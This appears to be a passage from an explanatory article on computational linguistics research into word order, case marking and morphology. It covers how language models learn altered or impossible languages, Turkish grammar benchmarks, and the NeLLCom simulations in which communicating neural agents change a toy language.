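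More modest changes affect learning less. In *Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?*, Xu, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025) took 100 million words each of English and Japanese Wikipedia and changed one ordering at a time, for instance turning *in the house* into *the house in*. Each change broke a pattern that most languages follow, such as having prepositions if the verb comes before the object. They found that models trained on the altered text ended with nearly the same perplexity as those trained on the original. The difference at the end of training was significant in only one of the ten comparisons, English with verb and object swapped.

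But the altered languages took longer to learn. Xu and colleagues also gave the models pairs of sentences, one with the right order for that language and one with the wrong order, and checked which one the model rated as more probable. Over the course of training, accuracy was lower for the altered language in all ten comparisons. Parser errors may explain some of this, since annotators found that about a quarter of the English verb–object swaps they checked were wrong. Bisazza's SOV English also kept English prepositions and relied on a parser, but translation networks trained on 1.9 million sentence pairs did only slightly worse with it.

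Noam Chomsky and others argued in 2023 that language models reveal little about human language because they learn "impossible" languages, which no human could learn, as well as human ones. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues replied in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024) by training GPT-2 on altered versions of English, with rules that involved reversing strings or counting words, for example. GPT-2 learned these versions less well than normal English.

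Critics dispute both the result and the comparison. Arzt and colleagues report that *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) found that the pattern did not hold across nine languages. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) calls the ranking of the altered languages arbitrary, because nobody has established what makes one language more impossible than another. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) cites follow-up work in which models easily learned several "impossible" languages but struggled with random shuffling. The entropy argument predicts this, since random shuffling makes a text less predictable for any learner.

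### Translating from a written grammar

Unlike the 2021 networks, a large language model can translate a language it was never trained on if its prompt describes the grammar. Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026) tested this in *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, using pairs of invented languages. Each grammar consisted of paired rules, so a verb phrase might be verb plus object in one language and object plus verb in the other. The model received the grammar and a sentence, and its translation counted as correct only if it matched the expected one exactly.

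In the tests of word order, OpenAI's GPT-5 translated from an SVO language into SVO, SOV or OVS. The target order made a negligible difference, even though OVS is very rare in such models' training text. Inflection had a strong effect. GPT-5 did best when neither language had verb endings that matched the subject. It did worst when only the target language had them, even though Petty and colleagues accepted any form of the right verb in that case. The model's most frequent errors were choosing the wrong word from the target vocabulary, leaving words untranslated and omitting words.

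The 2021 networks had also handled different fixed orders but lost accuracy in small samples when suffixes multiplied the word forms. The resemblance may be superficial, because GPT-5 had to look words up in a long prompt, while the 2021 networks had to learn them from examples. Petty and colleagues also tested only fixed orders and verb endings, not free word order or case marking. OpenAI has since released stronger models.

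None of these studies repeated the 2021 comparison of free and fixed word order with case marking across several training data sizes. That experiment is therefore still the main evidence that free-order languages need more data to be translated as well as fixed-order ones.

### Turkish and the cost of word endings

Bisazza and her colleagues at Groningen turned to a real free-order language with *TurBLiMP* (Başar, Padovani and colleagues, 2025), a test of Turkish grammar. It has 1,000 sentence pairs for each of 16 topics, and the sentences in each pair differ in one detail that makes one ungrammatical. For example, the Turkish verb for *trust* requires a dative ending on its object, so *zevkine güvenirim* ("I trust her taste") is correct and *zevkini güvenirim*, with the usual object ending, is not. A model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability.

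Başar and colleagues tested the effect of word order by rewriting pairs from two topics, both about case endings, in all six orders of subject, verb and object, which are all grammatical in Turkish. Even the best of the 13 models lost accuracy when the order changed or when the clause became part of a larger sentence. Başar and colleagues also collected ratings from 30 native speakers, who clearly separated correct from incorrect sentences overall, and found signs that word order affects models and people differently. The cause could be a bias towards fixed order, but it could equally be too few training examples, since four of the six orders are rare in written Turkish.

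Turkish word order also has limits that a random variant lacks. The object of a subordinate clause can't come just after that clause's verb, and one of the 16 topics tests this rule. A model of real Turkish has to learn which orders are allowed as well as handle the variety.

The Turkish Goldfish models give some idea of how much text a model needs to learn case endings. On pairs like the one with *trust*, where guessing would score 50%, the models trained on 5 and 10 MB of text scored 56% and 51%. Accuracy rose to 88% with 100 MB and 98% with 1,000 MB. The low scores with little text resemble the 2021 result, in which a network trained on only 10,000 sentence pairs gained nothing from case suffixes. But a model has to learn verb by verb where an unusual ending is needed, and that probably takes more text than learning the regular object ending. The models trained on more text also have more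 adjustable parameters, so text alone may not account for the improvement.

Some apparent grammatical errors may come from the way software splits words. Before a model reads a text, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into pieces from a fixed list, and the cuts may not fall where a linguist would put them. *BLiMPPI* (2026), a test of words such as *ever* that usually require a negative, gives a Turkish example. The Goldfish tokeniser starts both *duymadı* ("did not hear") and *duymayı* ("hearing", as an object) with the piece *duyma*, although *-ma-* is a negative only in the first. The 100 MB Goldfish model scored 63% on Turkish, its worst language. Another model, whose tokeniser splits the two forms differently, scored 76% after training on less text. The two models also differ in other ways, so the tokeniser explanation is still a hypothesis.

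In *A Morphology-Aware Evaluation of Turkish Syntax in Large Language Models*, Başar and Bisazza (2026) tested models on pairs of Turkish sentences. The number of word pieces and the length of the sentence predicted little about the models' scores. Models tended to do better when their tokenisers split words closer to the boundaries between stems and endings, and an uneven mix of endings in the test could noticeably shift the scores.

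*Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?* (Arnett and Bergen, 2024) studied the question across many more languages. It compared agglutinative languages, which have separable endings like those of Turkish, with fusional languages, whose endings tend to combine several meanings. Across 1,989 models covering 252 languages, perplexity was worse for agglutinative languages even when the models were trained on the same number of word pieces.

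The gap was not explained by tokenisers splitting words in the wrong places. In a sample of 22 languages, tokenisers split words at the boundaries of endings more often in agglutinative languages (66%) than in fusional ones (53%). Agglutinative texts needed 3.5% more word pieces for the same content, but this was unrelated to perplexity. An uneven spread of frequent and rare pieces explained only a small part of the gap.

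The amount of training text explained more of the gap between agglutinative and fusional languages. The same content can take several times as many bytes in one language as in another, because of the script and the length of the words, so datasets of equal size in bytes can hold different amounts of content. The Goldfish models' training data is adjusted for this, and among 154 of these models the gap was no longer statistically significant. Average perplexity was still about 8% higher for the agglutinative group, so a small disadvantage may remain. Arnett and Bergen conclude that no language is harder for a model because of its type of word formation.

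Their explanation cannot account for the cost of case suffixes in the small samples of 2021, since every English variant had the same content.

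## Simulated speakers who learn and change a language

With enough data, the translation networks of 2021 handled free order with case marking as well as they handled fixed order. This leaves it unclear why human languages tend to have either fixed order or case marking. A language with neither would be ambiguous, which explains why few exist, but not why fixed-order languages so often lack case marking. One hypothesis is that speakers avoid wasted effort, dropping case endings when word order already shows the roles and keeping them when it doesn't. Bisazza, Yuchen Lian and Tessa Verhoef tested whether networks would change a toy language in the same way.

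### An experiment with people

They modelled their main simulation on an experiment with human learners. Fedzechkina, Newport and Jaeger (2016), in *Balancing Effort and Information Transmission During Language Acquisition*, taught two toy languages to 40 English speakers, 20 per language, in three half-hour sessions. The participants watched short videos, such as one of a chef hugging a referee, and heard them described using a vocabulary of six nouns, four verbs and the marker *kah*, which followed two thirds of the objects. One group always heard SOV order, so the marker added no information. The other group heard SOV and OSV equally often and needed the marker to tell who was hugging whom.

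At the end of each session, the participants described new videos. By the third day, the fixed-order group marked only 41% of objects. The free-order group marked 71%, which was not significantly different from the 67% they had heard. Neither group changed the proportions of the word orders. The free-order group marked 85% of objects in OSV sentences but only 55% in SOV sentences. Such unevenness can be efficient. If a speaker always marks the object in OSV and never in SOV, a missing marker indicates SOV, so every sentence is clear.

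Fedzechkina and colleagues measured how uncertain a listener with perfect knowledge of the grammar would be about the roles:

$$H = \sum_f p(f)\,H(\text{roles} \mid f)$$

where $f$ is the form of the sentence, with or without a marker. In the original free-order language, a marked sentence leaves no uncertainty and an unmarked one leaves one bit, so $H = \tfrac{2}{3} \times 0 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 1$, or about 0.33 bits. By the third day, 12 of the 20 free-order learners had reduced this to zero. In the fixed-order group, where it was zero from the start, 14 of 20 shortened their sentences.

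All the participants spoke only English, which may have made dropping the marker feel natural. Ten other volunteers, all in the free-order group, failed the comprehension test, but including them did not change the results. The trade-off appeared even though the participants had nobody to talk to.

### Networks that only imitate

Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019), in *Word-order biases in deep-agent emergent communication*, looked for a similar trade-off in LSTM networks. Their toy languages described routes on a grid, so *left 2 right 1 up 3* meant two steps left, one step right and three steps up. In some versions, each phrase began with a marker such as *first* or *second*, so the phrases could appear in any order without confusion. A trained network taught a new network to produce and understand its sentences, and the new network then taught the next, for ten generations.

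In the fixed-order language with markers, the number of markers stayed constant even though they were redundant. Chaabouni and colleagues suggested that the markers survived because the networks were under no pressure to minimise effort. The free-order language became more regular. No network in the last generation used more than ten of the 120 possible orders of five phrases. The favoured orders differed between runs, so chance preferences had probably built up over the generations.

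In *The Effect of Efficient Messaging and Input Variability on Neural-Agent Iterated Language*, Lian, Bisazza and Verhoef (2021) tested this suggestion by having each teacher produce several sentences for a route and pass on the shortest. The sentences got shorter, but the speakers dropped whole phrases instead of the markers, and listeners could no longer work out the route.

They also tried a less regular starting language, a mixture of fixed order with markers, fixed order without markers and free order with markers. The proportions stayed fairly stable, even when each new network learned from only half the data. When they added the preference for short sentences, fixed order without markers took over within a few generations, as the effort hypothesis predicts. But the sentences kept shrinking until the language became unintelligible. Lian and colleagues concluded that a simulation also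 had to reward speakers for being understood.

### Networks that communicate

Lian, Bisazza and Verhoef built NeLLCom (Neural-agent Language Learning and Communication) for their 2023 paper *Communication Drives the Emergence of Language Universals in Neural Agents*. It pairs a speaker network with a listener network. Each meaning is a triplet of an action, the one who does it and the one it is done to, such as *chase, Tom, Jerry*. Ten characters and eight actions give 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 meanings. The speaker receives the three parts without any order, so the input cannot favour a particular word order. It then produces a sentence word by word, and the listener reads the sentence and predicts the three parts. Both networks use gated recurrent units (GRUs), which process words in sequence much as an LSTM does.

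The two languages have the same structure as those in the human experiment, with *mk* as the marker.

| | Fixed-order language | Free-order language |
|---|---|---|
| Word order | Always SOV | Half SOV, half OSV |
| Objects with a marker | Two thirds | Two thirds |
| "Tom chases Jerry" | Tom Jerry chase, *or* Tom Jerry mk chase | Tom Jerry chase, *or* Tom Jerry mk chase, *or* Jerry Tom chase, *or* Jerry mk Tom chase |

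In the first stage, supervised learning, the networks learn from example sentences for 480 meanings, and the researchers keep the other 240 for testing. A program generates a new sentence for each meaning in every round, so the networks cannot memorise which order or marker goes with which meaning.

The second stage has no example sentences. The speaker describes a meaning, the listener tries to recover it, and both receive the reward

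$$r = \log p(\text{action} \mid u) + \log p(\text{doer} \mid u) + \log p(\text{undergoer} \mid u)$$

where $u$ is the speaker's sentence and each $p$ is the probability that the listener gives to the correct answer. The reward is always zero or below, and it is highest when the listener is certain and right. Training makes sentences with high rewards more likely. Sentence length does not enter the formula, so the speaker gains nothing directly by leaving out a marker.

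After supervised learning alone, the speakers reproduced the word orders and markers in almost the same proportions as in the examples. Communication changed both languages. In the fixed-order language, markers became steadily rarer and 17 of 20 speakers ended up with shorter sentences. In the free-order language, marking fell more slowly, to about 55%, and the share of new meanings that the listener recovered rose from 38.7% to 61.5%.

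Lian and colleagues attribute the low starting score of 38.7% to the ambiguity of the free-order language, not to any weakness in the networks. A calculation from the paper's figures shows that ambiguity cannot be the whole explanation. An ideal listener would understand every marked sentence and guess correctly in half of the unmarked ones, for a score of

$$\tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{5}{6} \approx 83\%$$

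A listener that understood every marked sentence would score 67% even if it got every unmarked one wrong. The networks scored only 38.7% on new meanings, so they got at least two fifths of the marked sentences wrong. They scored 85.2% on meanings from the training set, so much of the problem was weak generalisation. The fixed-order networks had no such problem, although they learned from the same number of meanings. This resembles the 2021 finding that free-order languages need more data, but the inconsistent marking may also have made this free-order language harder to learn.

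The same calculation casts doubt on how much clearer the language became. The improved score of 61.5% is well below the 83% that an ideal listener would have reached in the original language, and average uncertainty about the roles hardly changed during communication. Much of the improvement may have come from listeners getting better at understanding the sentences.

The networks also dealt with ambiguity differently from people. As a group, the human learners kept both orders and continued to use the marker, but 14 of the 20 speaker networks came to prefer OSV and two came to prefer SOV. Like people, the networks used the marker more often in OSV sentences, for reasons that remain unclear. Several people made their sentences both shorter and clearer, but only one pair of networks clearly did so, by using SOV 76% of the time and keeping most markers for OSV.

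In most pairs, communication collapsed towards the end of the 60 training rounds. Lian and colleagues blame the training algorithm, REINFORCE, whose estimates of how to adjust the network can vary widely. Some speakers also failed to end their sentences and repeated the last words up to the ten-word limit, which affected about 15% of sentences by the final round. The researchers removed these repetitions before measuring length, so their finding that sentences became shorter concerns the use of markers and not the networks' full output.

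### Larger groups

Real speakers also listen, and they talk to more than one person. *NeLLCom-X* (Lian, Verhoef and Bisazza, 2024) extended the simulation by giving each simulated speaker both a speaking and a listening network, which share their representations of words and meanings. Each simulated speaker also periodically practises communicating with itself. Without this practice, the two partners in many pairs settled on opposite word orders, and each could interpret the other's sentences but no longer its own.

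Partners influenced each other's grammar. Speakers that had learned a neutral language, with SOV and OSV equally common and half the objects marked, moved towards whichever order their partner mostly used. They used more markers than before when their partner used both orders equally and marked 80% of objects.

Lian and colleagues then started all speakers with the neutral language and varied the group size, keeping the number of conversations per speaker about the same. They measured whether groups with freer word order also used more markers. The correlation was 0.32 in pairs and rose with group size to 0.73 in groups of 20. Pairs often kept redundant markers. Lack of practice does not seem to explain their weaker correlation, since doubling their training time raised it only to 0.33.

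The correlation for the largest groups is uncertain because the experiment had only ten groups of 20, compared with 100 pairs. By a standard approximation, a correlation of 0.73 across ten groups is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.9. The correlation's steady rise over four group sizes makes a real effect more plausible, but the size of the difference remains uncertain.

### Marking only some nouns

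Many languages mark some objects and leave others unmarked, a pattern called differential case marking. Spanish speakers say *Pepe ve la película* ("Pepe sees the film") but *Pepe ve a la actriz* ("Pepe sees the actress"), with *a* before the human object. One explanation is that listeners are more likely to mistake an actress than a film for the subject, so the marker is more useful before a human object.

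Experiments with people have given conflicting results about how this pattern arises. In 2012, Fedzechkina, Jaeger and Newport found that learners of a toy language began to mark nouns selectively without any conversation. Kenny Smith and Jennifer Culbertson adapted the experiment for more than 300 participants in 2020. They found selective marking when participants used the language with a simple chatbot, but not when participants had only learned it.

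*Simulating the Emergence of Differential Case Marking with Communicating Neural-Network Agents* (Lian, Bisazza and Verhoef, 2025) repeated the comparison with networks that had no concept of people or things. In the versions with object marking, ten nouns could be either subject or object, and another ten could only be objects. Marking the object-only nouns is redundant because they can have no other role. A third version applied the same design to subjects.

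Supervised learning again reproduced the proportions in the examples. During communication, speakers dropped many markers but kept slightly more where either noun could be the subject. This effect was statistically significant in all three languages. In the regression models, the odds of a marker were about 1.3 and 1.6 times as high for these sentences in the two object-marking languages, and twice as high in the subject-marking one. This supports Smith and Culbertson's view that communication matters. However, the human participants used more markers once they began to communicate, while the networks used fewer and relied mainly on word order.

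A language model can favour some marking systems without communicating. In *Differences in Typological Alignment in Language Models' Treatment of Differential Argument Marking*, Deng, Xu and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026) added markers to English film and television subtitles according to 18 rules and trained a small GPT-2 model on each version. "Natural" rules marked unusual cases, such as animate objects, and "inverse" rules marked the usual ones, such as inanimate objects. The models then had to choose between sentences with and without a marker. Among rules that depended on only one noun, accuracy averaged about 85% for natural rules and 68% for inverse ones.

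This result is compatible with the 2025 simulation because a rule may be easy to learn even if learners would not invent it. Deng and colleagues gave each model a consistent rule to learn, whereas the NeLLCom speakers started with markers that did not depend on the type of noun and had to develop a rule themselves.

How often the markers appeared may explain part of the GPT-2 result. The natural rule for animacy marked the object in 11% of the clauses the researchers altered, while its inverse marked it in 89%. Across all 18 rules, models tended to do worse when markers were more common ($r = -0.56$). Deng and colleagues found almost no such relation among the natural rules that depended on one noun, but there were only six such rules. They also trained only one model for each rule, so they could not measure how much results varied between runs.

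Human languages mark objects selectively far more often than subjects, and neither study reproduced this strong preference. The GPT-2 models averaged 79% on rules for objects and 74% on rules for subjects. In the NeLLCom simulation, the effect was, if anything, larger for subjects. Deng and colleagues suggest that the human preference comes from how people introduce and follow topics in conversation, which their training method did not capture.

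### Limits of the simulations

The NeLLCom languages described above had 19 words, or 29 in the 2025 study, and a single marker. Each sentence had one clause with the verb at the end. The verb's position may matter for the trade-off, and the simulations never put it between subject and object. *Cross-Linguistic Trade-Offs and Causal Relationships Between Cues to Grammatical Subject and Object*, a study of texts in 30 languages, found a strong inverse relation between case marking and rigid word order. It argues that rigid order and a verb between subject and object favour the loss of case marking, and that speakers can drop markers to save effort only once such conditions exist.

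All three NeLLCom studies of case marking and word order also used GRUs, so another kind of network might change the languages differently. Part of *Factors Influencing the Emergence of Dependency Length Minimization in Neural Agent Simulations* (Zhang, Verhoef and colleagues, 2026) compared GRUs with a simpler recurrent network on another human tendency, keeping grammatically linked words close together. Some effects depended on the type of network. The human preference appeared only when the listener had to interpret each sentence as it came in, and communication alone did not consistently produce it.

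The results also depend on how common the markers are at the start. With 67% marking, speakers of the free-order language often kept the marker even after settling on one word order, but with 50% they tended to drop it. Lian and colleagues chose 50% for the group experiments because a higher share might lead networks to keep markers simply for being common. In preliminary tests for the 2025 study, however, markers that started at 50% tended to disappear altogether, so the researchers used languages with 60% or 67% marking.
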